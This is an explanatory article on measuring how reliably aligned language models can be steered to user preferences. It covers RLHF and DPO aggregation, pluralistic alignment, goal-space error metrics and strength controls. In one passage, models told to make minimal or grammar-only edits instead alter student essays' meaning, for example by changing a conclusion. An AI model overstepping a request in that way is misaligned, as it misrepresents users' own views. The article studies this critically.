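# Measuring whether an aligned language model can be steered to new preferences

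## What does it mean to steer an aligned model to a new preference?

A large language model produces text by predicting what comes next, piece by piece. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, then train it again to give people useful, truthful and harmless answers. Most researchers call this second stage alignment, and it usually aims at one standard of a good answer for everybody. Steerability is how reliably the model's output follows a requested preference setting, which is what a particular user or developer wants instead of that standard. Some papers call this controllability.

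A woman who has just had a diagnosis might want medical explanations that are brief but not blunt. The model's default answer, four hundred words with a caveat in every paragraph, would be too long for her. A two-line answer that opens with the survival rate would be brief but too blunt. Her request is ordinary, but the people whose choices shaped the model may well have wanted something else.

### One score for everybody

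OpenAI described the usual method for aligning language models, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). About 40 hired labellers wrote good answers to sample prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. Labellers then ranked four to nine model responses to the same prompt, and each ranking produced many pairs of a preferred and a rejected response. The researchers used these pairs to train a reward model, a second network that scores any response with a single number. They then adjusted the language model so that its responses scored highly.

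A formula called the Bradley–Terry model connects the pairs to the numbers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the probability that a person prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ on prompt $x$ as

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

where $r$ is the reward. Only the gap between the two rewards matters. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of one point gives 73%, and a gap of two gives 88%. Training the reward model means finding the scores under which the labellers' recorded choices are as probable as possible.

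The optimisation step then looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how heavy the penalty is. Without the penalty, the model could start producing strange text that the reward model scores highly by mistake. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, optimises the same objective without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It trains the language model directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

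The reward $r(x,y)$ depends only on a prompt and a response, so it leaves out who made the choice. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such missing information hidden context and illustrates it with a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on pooled feedback from all users therefore teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which greatly harms the few students who need it.

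Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the reward learned by this procedure ranks responses by their Borda count, which measures how often a response wins against the alternatives but not how much people care. The procedure therefore doesn't quite fit the "average" preference, although people often describe it that way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the grant information is worth 10 points to each of the 20% of students who are poor and takes 1 point from each of the others. The average student gains 1.2 points from it, yet it loses 80% of the comparisons, so it gets the lower reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can recover the true average from anonymous comparisons in every case. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) extends the Borda result to DPO. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures the loss as the best attainable average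 benefit divided by the one achieved, so a distortion of 2 means users get half of what they could have had.

Optimisation then increases the majority's lead. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) consider a population in which 80% prefer one response and 20% the other. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap in reward is $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, about 1.39. The optimal model multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, so at $\beta = 0.1$, which is within the usual range, the gap grows to 13.9. If the starting model gave both responses equally often, the final one favours the majority's choice by about a million to one, giving it 99.9999% of the time.

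The same arithmetic also amplifies a milder split. In an example from Gârbacea (2026), *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, 60% of annotators like direct answers and 40% like nuanced caveats, and the split becomes roughly 98 to 2. These figures describe the optimum of the training objective, which a real run need not reach. The shift toward the majority does occur in practice, at least in small and old models. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) reports DPO runs on GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B in which the fit to majority preferences improved, while the fit to minority preferences started out wrong and got worse.

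However, not all disagreement between raters is a matter of taste. Slocum and colleagues mention a widely used preference dataset in which raters disagree 37% of the time, probably in large part because of random error. In that case, giving the majority some extra weight reduces the noise. OpenAI's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, but we can't tell from anonymous pairs how much of the remaining disagreement came from preference and how much from haste. Even so, OpenAI's researchers wrote in 2022 that no one could train a system aligned to everyone's preferences at once, and suggested models that developers could condition on the preferences of particular groups.

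### Steerability and steerable pluralism

He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, define alignment as optimisation towards a global preference that stays fixed when the model is in use. They define controllability as the model systematically varying its behaviour in response to preferences the user specifies, with outputs that are consistent with those preferences. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, add that a steerable model reliably satisfies a wide set of goals, including rare ones. They point out that benchmarks drawn from real chats contain plenty of requests for "more formal and longer" and few for "more formal but shorter". Requests for "brief but not blunt" may also be rare, if short answers in the training data tend to be curt.

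An aligned model can also be steerable, because a fixed preference can include a preference for doing as the user asks. Labellers reward answers that follow instructions, and OpenAI found that its preference-trained models followed explicit constraints, such as a limit of two paragraphs, more often than GPT-3 did. But according to *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026), when a request conflicts with the trained manner of a generic, accommodating assistant, the model often keeps that manner.

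Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, call the wider aim steerable pluralism. A model is steerably pluralistic with respect to a set of attributes (values, schools of thought or groups of people) if its response to a query faithfully reflects whichever attribute in the set it is given. They contrast this with two other kinds of pluralism. An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers, and a distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as some population would. The woman with the diagnosis would get several explanations from an Overton-pluralistic model. A distributionally pluralistic model would give her a brief answer on some days and a long one on others, in proportion to how often the population would give each. A steerably pluralistic model would give her the brief answer every time. *Reflections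 and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalisation as a case of steerable pluralism, with a single user's values as the attribute.

The definition leaves open which attributes are acceptable, and "faithfully" is hard to define. A broad attribute, such as "answer as an elderly patient would like", invites stereotypes. For trade-offs between scored objectives, Sorensen and colleagues give a more exact condition. When steered to a given trade-off, the model must do at least as well on it as when steered to any other. This condition is weak on its own, because a model that ignored every setting would tie and so meet it. The benchmark they sketch therefore also adds up the model's scores on each trade-off when steered to it.

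### What a setting looks like and where it acts

A preference setting can take three forms.

- **Weights** are numbers that say how much each objective counts, such as 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for brevity. They are precise, but they cover only qualities that somebody has found a way to score.
- **A description** puts the preference into words: "keep it short, and be gentle with bad news". It can mention anything, and the model has to work out what the words require.
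- **Examples of choices** are pairs of responses with a mark on the one the user preferred. She need not explain herself, but a handful of pairs fits many different explanations of her taste.

Weights matter most where objectives conflict. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, counted how often this happens in HelpSteer, a dataset of responses with human ratings. Among pairs of responses that tied on neither conciseness nor helpfulness, the more concise response was the less helpful one 77% of the time. A request for brevity therefore usually means giving up some helpfulness, and someone must specify how much.

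A setting in any of these forms has to act somewhere. Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *AI Steerability 360*, sort the methods by where they intervene:

- **The prompt.** The user or developer adds text to the input and leaves the model alone. For most users this is the only route, as Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, observe, because the others take computing power or access to the model's internals.
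- **The model's parameters.** Further training, or merging several trained models, changes the stored numbers that define the model. The change persists until someone undoes it.
- **Internal activations.** These are the intermediate values that the model computes as it processes a text. A developer can shift them in a chosen direction, for instance away from flattery, and the shift lasts only while the method is switched on.
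- **The output.** A developer can alter how the model picks its next word, or let it write several responses and keep the one closest to the request. Choosing among samples in this way goes by the name best-of-N.

The form in which a preference is expressed and the place where it is applied can vary independently. He and colleagues write each objective's weight into the prompt as a number. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes two alternatives that start with a separate specialist model for each objective. The first averages the specialists' parameters in proportion to the weights, and the second mixes their next-word predictions in the same proportions.

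### Four senses of "new"

When a paper reports that a model adapts to new or "unseen" preferences, the phrase can mean very different things.

In the mildest sense, a new preference is a new combination of known weights. He and colleagues trained on eleven mixes of two objectives, from all of one to all of the other in steps of a tenth, and then tested mixes in between, such as 0.43 and 0.57. They describe this as interpolation. The training set includes both extremes, so every new mix lies between mixes used in training.

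A new objective is different from a new weighting of existing ones. If the developers trained on scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, no pair of weights on those scores expresses the tact that the woman wants.

A description is new when it asks for something the model hasn't practised. A model may have had plenty of practice with "be brief" but none with a paragraph about how to break bad news. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that steering gets steadily worse as the requested behaviour is specified more tightly, so success at one level of detail is a poor guide to success at the next.

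Last, the person may be new, meaning that the main training used none of her data, though the model may get a few examples of her choices to help it adapt. OpenAI ran an early, limited version of this test in 2022, when it hired a second group of labellers, who had produced no training data, to compare the models' outputs. This tested only whether newcomers liked the shared model. Adjusting the model to an individual newcomer is a harder problem, which reward models fitted to single users address.

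A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose users can adjust a model's brevity and tact, and it handles every mix of the two. It will serve the woman well once someone finds her mix, but it may still fail the next patient, who cares mostly about seeing the evidence. A model can also satisfy a new person because her tastes are common, even if it can't follow an unfamiliar description. And a model that follows a new description exactly will disappoint a user who described herself badly.

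### What a test can measure

For any of these senses of "new", a test may check whether the model moves toward the new setting, whether it changes by the right amount, or whether the person is better served. Suppose the woman's default answers run to 400 words and she would like about 150. An answer of 380 words passes a test that checks only whether a request for brevity shortens the text, but it fails a test of amount. An answer of 30 words also fails the test of amount because it overshoots, and it is very likely blunt. Chang and colleagues use "miscalibration" to mean too much or too little change in the quality the user asked about, and they measure it separately from side effects, which are changes nobody requested.

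Word counts and tone scores can't establish whether steering a model serves the user better. She might get the tactful 150-word answer she asked for and find that she misses the caveats. He et al. scored responses with reward models instead of people, so their experiments bear on whether a model reaches the requested setting, but not on whether the user benefits. The evidence on user benefit is mixed. Gârbacea cites gains of 15 to 30% for personalised models over ordinary ones on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised language tasks, but higher task scores don't necessarily mean that users find the answers better. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) points to other work in which models with no personalisation often matched or beat personalised ones, both in predicting users' preferences and in response quality.

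## How far does the output land from the request, and what else changes?

If a patient asks for a shorter explanation and gets one that is both too short and too blunt, a word count captures only the first problem. Chang and colleagues measure both at once. They treat each text quality, such as length or formality, as an axis from 0 to 1, so that any text becomes a point in what they call goal-space. A request to rewrite a text then involves three points: the source text, the target the user has in mind, and the model's output.

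### Distance and direction

Write $z_0$ for the source, $z^*$ for the target and $\hat z$ for the output. The steering error is the straight-line distance between target and output:

$$\text{steering error} = \|z^* - \hat z\|$$

On its own, this distance can't separate a model that stopped halfway from one that went the full distance and changed something else on the way. Chang and colleagues therefore split the error $e = z^* - \hat z$ into a part $e_\parallel$ that lies along the requested movement, from source to target, and a part $e_\perp$ at right angles to it. They then define

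$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{\|e_\parallel\|}{\|z^* - z_0\|} \qquad \text{orthogonality} = \frac{\|e_\perp\|}{\|\hat z - z_0\|}$$

Miscalibration is the overshoot or shortfall as a share of the requested movement. Orthogonality is the sideways movement as a share of the actual movement. Zero is the best score on all three metrics.

Suppose the axes are reading difficulty and formality, and a user wants to move a text from (0.3, 0.4) to (0.7, 0.4). On the scales Chang and colleagues use, this means raising it from roughly a sixth-grade American reading level to a tenth-grade one without changing its formality. The output lands at (0.6, 0.7), so it is harder to read, but not quite as hard as she wanted, and considerably more formal. The error is (0.1, −0.3), so the steering error is $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.3^2} = 0.316$. The requested movement has length 0.4 and the output falls 0.1 short along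 it, so miscalibration is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. The text moved 0.3 along each axis, a total distance of 0.424. The sideways part of that movement, the change in formality, is 0.3, so orthogonality is 0.3/0.424, or 0.71.

Orthogonality is the sine of the angle between the direction the user requested and the direction the text moved. A score of 0.71 means the text moved at 45 degrees to the request, with one step sideways for every step forward, or at 135 degrees, which has the same sine. Orthogonality doesn't depend on distance, so a light edit and a drastic one at the same angle get the same score, though the drastic edit drifts further to the side. A model can therefore improve on miscalibration while its steering error barely falls, because it moves the text further towards the target but at the same angle, so the sideways drift grows too.

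When a request names several qualities, orthogonality also includes requested changes made in the wrong proportions, along with unrequested changes. Suppose a user wants a text 0.4 more formal and 0.4 longer, and the model makes it 0.4 more formal but leaves the length unchanged. The model changed nothing she hadn't asked about. But the request ran diagonally between two axes and the text moved along only one, so it is again 45 degrees off and orthogonality is 0.71.

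### The rewriting test

Chang and colleagues measured four qualities with fixed rules. For reading difficulty they used the Flesch–Kincaid grade, which estimates the American school grade a reader needs:

$$0.39 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

The formality measure, the Heylighen–Dewaele score, rises with the share of nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles in a text, and falls with the share of pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections. Lexical diversity is measured as the average number of words a text runs before the proportion of distinct words drops below a threshold, usually 0.72. Length is measured in words. A program can compute all four measures, and always gives the same text the same scores. If a language model judged the texts instead, a large error might be the judge's mistake rather than the tested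 model's.

To put the qualities on a common scale, they scored 8,303 news articles, Reddit posts, passages from novels and recaps of television episodes, then rescaled each quality so that the middle 95% of its scores ran from 0 to 1. The range from 0 to 1 covers grades 2.8 to 12.9 for reading difficulty and 78 to 1,509 words for length.

The main test has 64 source texts with 32 goals each, or 2,048 requests. Each request asks for a change of 0.1 to 0.7, up or down, in three of the four qualities, chosen at random, while the fourth should stay the same. A template turns the numbers into words, such as "make it longer, use less diverse language, and more formal". It adds "slightly" for changes below 0.2 and "much" for changes above 0.5. Since these words cover ranges, Chang and colleagues sort targets and outputs into the same bands before scoring. On this scale, the patient who wants 400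 words cut to 150 is asking for a change of about 0.17, so the template would turn her request into "slightly shorter".

The sampling is deliberately even, so unusual combinations of changes come up about as often as common ones. Chang and colleagues also ran the test with source texts drawn as they naturally occur, and the scores were similar, if anything slightly worse. They take this as a sign that the failures aren't confined to one kind of goal. However, both runs drew the requested changes from the same even spread, so the comparison doesn't show how models would score on the mix of requests that people really send.

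### What the models did

Chang and colleagues published the work at the AAAI conference in March 2026, but the models date from 2025 or earlier. They include GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, Meta's Llama 3 family, Qwen3 and small versions of DeepSeek-R1.

The median steering error was 0.452 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.429 for GPT-4.1, compared with 0.770 for picking a random level for each quality. An error of 0.452 spread evenly over the four qualities would put the text off by about two school grades and more than 300 words, with similar misses in formality and diversity. The random baseline is easy to beat, because leaving the text unchanged gives an error equal to the size of the request, which is 0.52 when a user asks for a change of 0.3 in each of three qualities.

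Larger models came closer to the requested amount. Median miscalibration was 0.667 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.455 for the 70B version. Vague wording accounts for some of the remaining error, since the test assigns "slightly" a specific amount that the model isn't given. But it can't account for all of it. *RephQA* (2025), a test of answers to public health questions, gave four open models numerical reading grades to hit and reports that they moved in the right direction but still missed the targets.

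Orthogonality hardly improved with model size. Llama-3.3-70B had the best median of any model at 0.718, or about 46 degrees away from the requested direction. A step in a random direction through four dimensions would have a median score of about 0.91, so the models did better than chance, but not by much. Each request named three of the four qualities, so part of the 0.718 must come from changing those three in the wrong proportions. The published medians don't separate this error from changes to the fourth quality.

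When requests asked for harder text without mentioning formality, Llama-3.3-70B tended to make the text more formal too. The two qualities often go together in ordinary writing, but nothing in the formulas forces them to. The median steering error was 0.404 when a request asked for both to move in the same direction, and 0.535 when it asked for them to move in opposite directions, as in "harder to read but less formal". GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Qwen3 showed the same pattern. This is the best evidence in the study that sampling evenly matters, because the error on a benchmark made up mostly of familiar combinations would be closer to 0.404.

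### Prompts, repeated samples and further training

Rewording the prompt brought the size of the changes closer to the request but did little to reduce side effects. One variant added a line forbidding any other change, even if the prose became awkward. On Llama-3.1-8B, dropping that line and adding concrete editing advice cut median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444. Including the line with a direct request reduced orthogonality (the measure of side effects) somewhat, but it stayed high under every wording.

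Best-of-N sampling worked better. With four attempts per request, Llama-3.1-8B reached a median steering error of 0.404, lower than GPT-4.1's with a single attempt. Each further doubling of the number of attempts reduced the error by at most 0.031, so even 128 attempts, five doublings later, can have brought it no lower than about 0.25. However, Chang and colleagues selected the response nearest to the target's coordinates, which an ordinary user doesn't have.

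They then trained Llama-3.1-8B by reinforcement learning, penalizing steering error. To keep things simple, they used only reading difficulty and formality, asked for a change in one at a time, and tested on 64 new texts with 16 goals each. The figures below are means on this easier task, so they can't be compared with the medians above.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
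|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Best of 128, before training | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained on miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained on orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Trained on full steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Training on the full error clearly reduced that error, and one attempt by the trained model beat the best of 128 by the original. However, side effects got slightly worse on average. The paper's text reports that orthogonality fell from 0.147 to 0.121, but its table lists 0.121 for best-of-128 sampling and 0.160 for the trained model.

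The original model's low orthogonality score is misleading because the model simply copied the source text in 135 of the 1,024 cases (13.2%). A copy has no side effects, so it gets a perfect orthogonality score even though it does nothing the user asked for. If each copy counted as zero, the model averaged about 0.169 on the texts it did change, slightly above the trained model's 0.160. Its tendency to change too little also shows in its average miscalibration of 0.986. A copy scores exactly 1 on that measure, so the model's outputs were typically about as far off along the requested direction as an unedited text. Orthogonality is a poor training goal by itself. Training on it alone almost eliminated side effects but raised miscalibration to 1.463, which is worse than leaving the text unchanged.

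The claim that training disentangled the two qualities needs the same care. Chang and colleagues tested the trained model on requests for two changes at once, which it had not practised. Before training, mean orthogonality was 0.216 for easy requests, where the two changes usually go together, and 0.330 for hard ones, where they don't. After training, the figures were 0.322 and 0.317. The gap of 0.114 nearly disappeared, but about nine tenths of the shift came from the easy requests getting worse, and the hard ones improved by only 0.013. Some of the decline may have occurred because the model stopped copying, which had made the earlier scores look better. Side effects became about equal for both kinds of request, but that doesn't mean there were fewer of them.

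Individual rewrites do show the model learning something useful. One request asked for a rambling Reddit post to be more formal and easier to read. The original model replaced short words with long ones, which raised the reading grade from 6.0 to 13.2. The trained model also chose more formal words, but it cut the average sentence length from 22.5 words to 12.5, and the reading grade was 5.8. This is a best case, because Chang and colleagues picked the example that showed the largest improvement in side effects.

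Developers with access to a model's internal activations can also steer it by changing them, but this has side effects too. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) tested such methods on two Gemma-2 models, using eleven measures of unwanted change. Stronger steering generally caused more unwanted change, and no activation method had a uniformly better trade-off between reaching the target and avoiding side effects than putting the request in the prompt. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured how steering towards each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three open-weight models. The effects were often asymmetric, so steering towards one behaviour could affect a second differently from how steering towards the second affected the first. They were also largely predictable. The size of an effect depended mainly on the target behaviour,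 and the unsteered model's internal representations predicted its direction well. A developer could use such predictions to decide what to check before using the method.

### Outputs that exist but that users can't reach

The gains from repeated sampling show that a model can write better answers than it usually does. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, draw this distinction formally. Let $r$ be how much a user values an output, $r^*_X$ the value of the best output imaginable, $r^*_S$ the value of the best output the model is capable of, and $r(h)$ the value of what the user actually ends up with. Then

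$$r^*_X - r(h) = \underbrace{(r^*_X - r^*_S)}_{\text{producibility gap}} + \underbrace{(r^*_S - r(h))}_{\text{steerability gap}}$$

If the patient would give 10 points to the ideal explanation, 9 to the best one the model could write, and 5 to the one she gets, the producibility gap is 1 and the steerability gap is 4. A more capable model would help her very little, and she instead needs a better way to steer this one toward the explanations it can already write.

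Vafa and colleagues measure the second gap by sampling an output from a model, showing it to a person, and asking that person to get the same model to reproduce it. The researchers then know the person's goal and that the model can produce it, so they don't have to work out what people want or what a model could produce.

Their larger study used ten image generators, 554 goal images and 277 participants, who had five attempts each. Other people rated the results unsatisfactory 60% of the time. The fifth image was closer to the goal than the first in 62% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. Much of the progress was luck. A language model that rewrote the user's first prompt without seeing the goal achieved 52% of the human improvement with the same number of tries, and 87% with 20 tries. Participants' poor descriptions explain only part of the problem, since judges thought 54% of first prompts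 described the goal image better than they described the image the model had made from them.

A smaller study tested the language models GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two Gemini models and Llama-3.3-70B. In it, 62 people tried to turn a news headline into one of 118 goal headlines that the model had written in a particular style and tone. Raters were very satisfied with about 18% of the results, and the average rating was 2.54 on a scale from 1 to 4. The last attempt beat the first in 47% of cases, which is no better than chance.

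These numbers probably overstate how hard steering is in ordinary use. To stop people from dictating the answer, Vafa and colleagues barred them from using words in the goal headline that weren't also in the original. A real user could use those words, and would usually accept many different headlines, whereas the study required a particular one. The failure to improve over five attempts is harder to dismiss, although the ban may have contributed to it.

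The study also shows that limiting a model's range of outputs can raise its steerability score. When Vafa and colleagues restricted an image generator to a few random seeds (the starting values behind each image), people steered it more successfully, but it could no longer come as close to images from other models. A model with only one possible output would be perfectly steerable but nearly useless, because, like a model that copies the source text, it would score well without giving users what they need.

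Changing the interface helped without this drawback. In a further study, 500 participants either rewrote their prompts or chose among variations that the system suggested. With suggestions tuned by reinforcement learning, the final image was better than the first 74% of the time, compared with 55% for rewriting prompts. The study used an old image model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, so the figures may not carry over to text. Still, the results give some support for letting users express a preference by choosing between examples, particularly when they can't put it into words.

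Chang and colleagues generated every prompt in their test from a template, without users. Their steering error therefore measures how a model responds to a fixed way of asking. Someone who can reword a request and try again might do better or worse.

### What the formulas miss

One rewrite by the reinforcement-trained model shows that a readability formula can differ greatly from a reader's experience. The model was asked to make a news story about a sacked talent-show judge much more informal. It added "like" and "you know" throughout and said the judge was "totally getting roasted on Twitter". The formality score fell from 56.7 to 39.4, as requested. But the filler lengthened the average sentence from 23 words to 33, which raised the Flesch–Kincaid grade from 9.9 to 12.6. Few readers would say the text had become nearly three school years harder, though by the metric the rise is a serious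 side effect and accounts for virtually all of the remaining steering error.

Studies with human raters suggest that this is a general weakness. *Readability Reconsidered* (2025) ranked readability metrics by how well they matched people's judgements on five datasets. Three versions of an LLM judge had average ranks between 2.4 and 3.2, while two Flesch formulas had average ranks of 11.6 and 11.8. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) gives a medical example close to the patient's case. People rated a research summary 4.05 out of 5 for readability, although it contained "acute respiratory distress syndrome", which the formulas penalise heavily. The summary defined the term as "a very serious lung disease", which helps readers, but the formulas don't take definitions into account.

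Chang and colleagues compared their rules with judgments from Llama-3.1-8B. The model agreed with the rules about which of two texts ranked higher 67% of the time on diversity, 73% on both reading difficulty and formality, and 84% on length, where guessing would give 50%. This shows some relation, but the model was small and no people judged the texts. The paper presents the four rules as an illustration, and the geometry would work equally well with better measures, but the results depend on the rules it used.

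None of the four axes measures meaning. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku to revise 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars. They used embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text's meaning, to compare the results with the students' own revisions. The models shifted the essays further than the students had, and in a common direction, even when told to make minimal edits or correct only the grammar. One student concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku, asked for grammar corrections, removed the "perhaps" and added "until we can implement them efficiently to truly reap their advantages". The models had also seen an expert's comments on each essay, which may have encouraged some rewriting, but the students had the same comments and changed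 their essays less. An edit like Claude Haiku's might barely move a text in goal-space, yet the writer could reasonably consider it the worst side effect.

### Newer models

No one appears to have published results of the goal-space test on models released in 2026, so we don't know whether 0.452 would now be 0.4 or 0.1. *Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026) comes closest to a replication. It had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rewrite 300 personal stories under three instructions: improve the story, improve it while keeping the author's voice, and simply rewrite it. It scored the 2,700 rewrites on 13 rule-based markers of style, including the measure of lexical diversity that Chang and colleagues used.

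All three models moved all 13 markers in the same direction. Vocabulary became more varied and words longer, while contractions and first-person pronouns became rarer. Longer words tend to raise the Flesch–Kincaid grade and fewer pronouns raise the formality score, so this looks like the same drift towards harder and more formal text. Asking the models to keep the author's voice reduced the size of the changes by 32% but left their direction largely the same. This instruction was better at stopping the models from adding flourishes than from removing the author's contractions and pronouns. Van Nuenen set no numerical targets, so steering error can't be calculated from the study. Because "improve" invites changes, the voice-preserving condition is the fairest evidence of unwanted ones.

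Asking a model to change one quality also still changes others. In *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, Panigrahi and August (2026) had models including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer 98 scientific questions at five levels of complexity. Length changed most consistently with the requested level, and DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote more at every step up for 99% of the questions. Jargon rose at every step for only 46% of questions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model on that measure. The change in length was partly desirable, since 12 of the 16 people in a preliminary study wanted simpler answers to be shorter. But a longer answer with no more technical content is a poor response to someone who asked for a more advanced one.

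For qualities that a program can compute, checking and correcting the output works much better than asking once. In *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation*, Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues (2026) asked models for text within a target range of reading grades, usually two grades wide. A single prompt to GPT-5 mini, Grok 4.1 Fast or Gemini 3 Flash produced text in that range in 21.1 to 31.6% of cases, depending on the model. They also built a loop in which software measures the grade and has the model replace words or restructure sentences. The software keeps an edit only if it brings the text closer to the range and preserves enough of the names, numbers and keywords. Within five rounds, the loop succeeded in 92.5 to 98.8% of runs on GPT-5 mini, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek-V3.2.

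The two conditions aren't perfectly matched, since the single prompts started from a topic and the loop from an existing passage, but the difference is far too large for that alone to explain. The loop also needed only about two rounds of edits on average, while best-of-N sampling was still improving slowly at 128 attempts. Zhou and colleagues point out that the loop optimises the same formulas used to judge its success, so the result shows control over a computed grade, not over how hard people find the text. Their content check also detects missing facts but not altered ones, so it could miss an edit like the one to the student's conclusion about self-driving cars.

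## Does asking for more of a quality produce the right amount more?

A patient who finds the explanations she gets too blunt might ask for "slightly gentler" today and "much gentler" tomorrow, or move a slider from 3 to 6. Chang and colleagues' measure of miscalibration scores each request separately, but you can see some properties of a strength control only by comparing its outputs at several settings.

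Suppose a control for tact has five settings, and readers rate the tact of the resulting answers from 0 to 100. These are the average ratings for three invented controls:

| Setting | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control A | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 |
| Control B | 46 | 48 | 50 | 52 | 54 |
| Control C | 10 | 12 | 14 | 88 | 90 |

Ratings rise with every setting for all three controls, so each has a perfect rank correlation between setting and rating. But B's ratings barely change, and nearly all of C's increase comes between settings 3 and 4. Averages can also hide inconsistency across prompts. Setting 3 of control A might average 50 because its answers are rated 20 on questions about surgery and 80 on questions about diet. Finally, the controls aren't independent if turning up tact also makes answers longer or weakens a separate control for brevity.

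How much this matters depends on who is using the control. Someone who reads each answer and can readjust the slider mainly needs higher settings to produce more of the quality, over a wide enough range. A developer who picks one setting for thousands of conversations also needs equal steps on the slider to produce equal changes, and each setting to have a similar effect across conversations, because nobody will be there to correct it.

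### Ten levels of anger

Zhou, Yao and colleagues introduced the usual test of strength control in *Evaluating the Smooth Control of Attribute Intensity in Text Generation with LLMs* (2024). They asked models to answer queries at ten levels, from 0 to 9, of anger, happiness, formality, understandability or conciseness. GPT-4-turbo wrote the 1,500 queries. The paper gives both 300 and 500 as the number per quality, but only 300 fits the total.

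Conciseness is easy to measure by counting words, but there is no such count for anger. Zhou and colleagues therefore showed GPT-4 two responses at a time, asked which was more intense, and converted its choices into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If two responses have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the probability that the judge picks A as the angrier one is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

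This is the Bradley–Terry formula used for reward models, in different units. With a gap of 100 points, the higher-rated response should be picked 64% of the time. On the anger scale, "Let's work on this issue together" scores about 860 points and "I won't tolerate this madness!" about 2,134. Each of the ten levels is about 140 points wide, so GPT-4 should pick the angrier of two responses one level apart about 69% of the time.

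Human annotators comparing pairs of responses agreed with the ratings about as often as the formula predicts, across a wide range of rating gaps. Individual ratings can still look odd. For example, "We're not on the same page" is rated angrier than "I'm quite upset about this", and many readers would reverse them.

The main measure, Mean-MAE, compares the average rating $r_c$ at each level $c$ with a straight line between the lowest and highest ratings the researchers wanted the control to cover:

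$$r_c^* = R_{\min} + \frac{c}{9}(R_{\max} - R_{\min}) \qquad \text{Mean-MAE} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{c=0}^{9} |r_c - r_c^*|$$

The paper's text describes an average, but its formula leaves out the 1/10 and so gives a sum. The results appear to be in levels, not Elo points, so GPT-4's score of 0.51 for anger means an error of about half a level if it is an average, or a twentieth of a level if it is a sum. The average is much more plausible. If the scores are averages, a model that ignored the setting and always wrote at the middle of the range would score 2.5.

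Because Mean-MAE averages the ratings before taking the error, responses that are too angry can cancel out responses that are too calm. A second measure, Mean-STD, captures this spread by averaging the standard deviation of the ratings at each level. A third, relevance, is GPT-4-turbo's judgement of whether the response still addresses the query, since a model could otherwise score well on anger with an angry response that ignores the query.

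### The wording needs calibration

The researchers didn't simply put "level 7" in the prompt. For each model and quality they tried 20 phrases, such as "slightly relaxed" and "extremely enraged", on separate questions and kept the sequence that worked best. They then repeated the test with phrases selected on other models, and with one set of adverbs for every quality, running from "extremely not" to "extremely". This is how GPT-4's average error changed:

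| Phrases given to GPT-4 | Anger | Happiness | Formality | Understandability | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected for GPT-4 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Selected on other models | 0.85 | 1.25 | 1.29 | 2.30 | 1.63 |
| Same adverbs for every quality | 1.00 | 1.76 | 1.75 | 2.01 | 7.17 |

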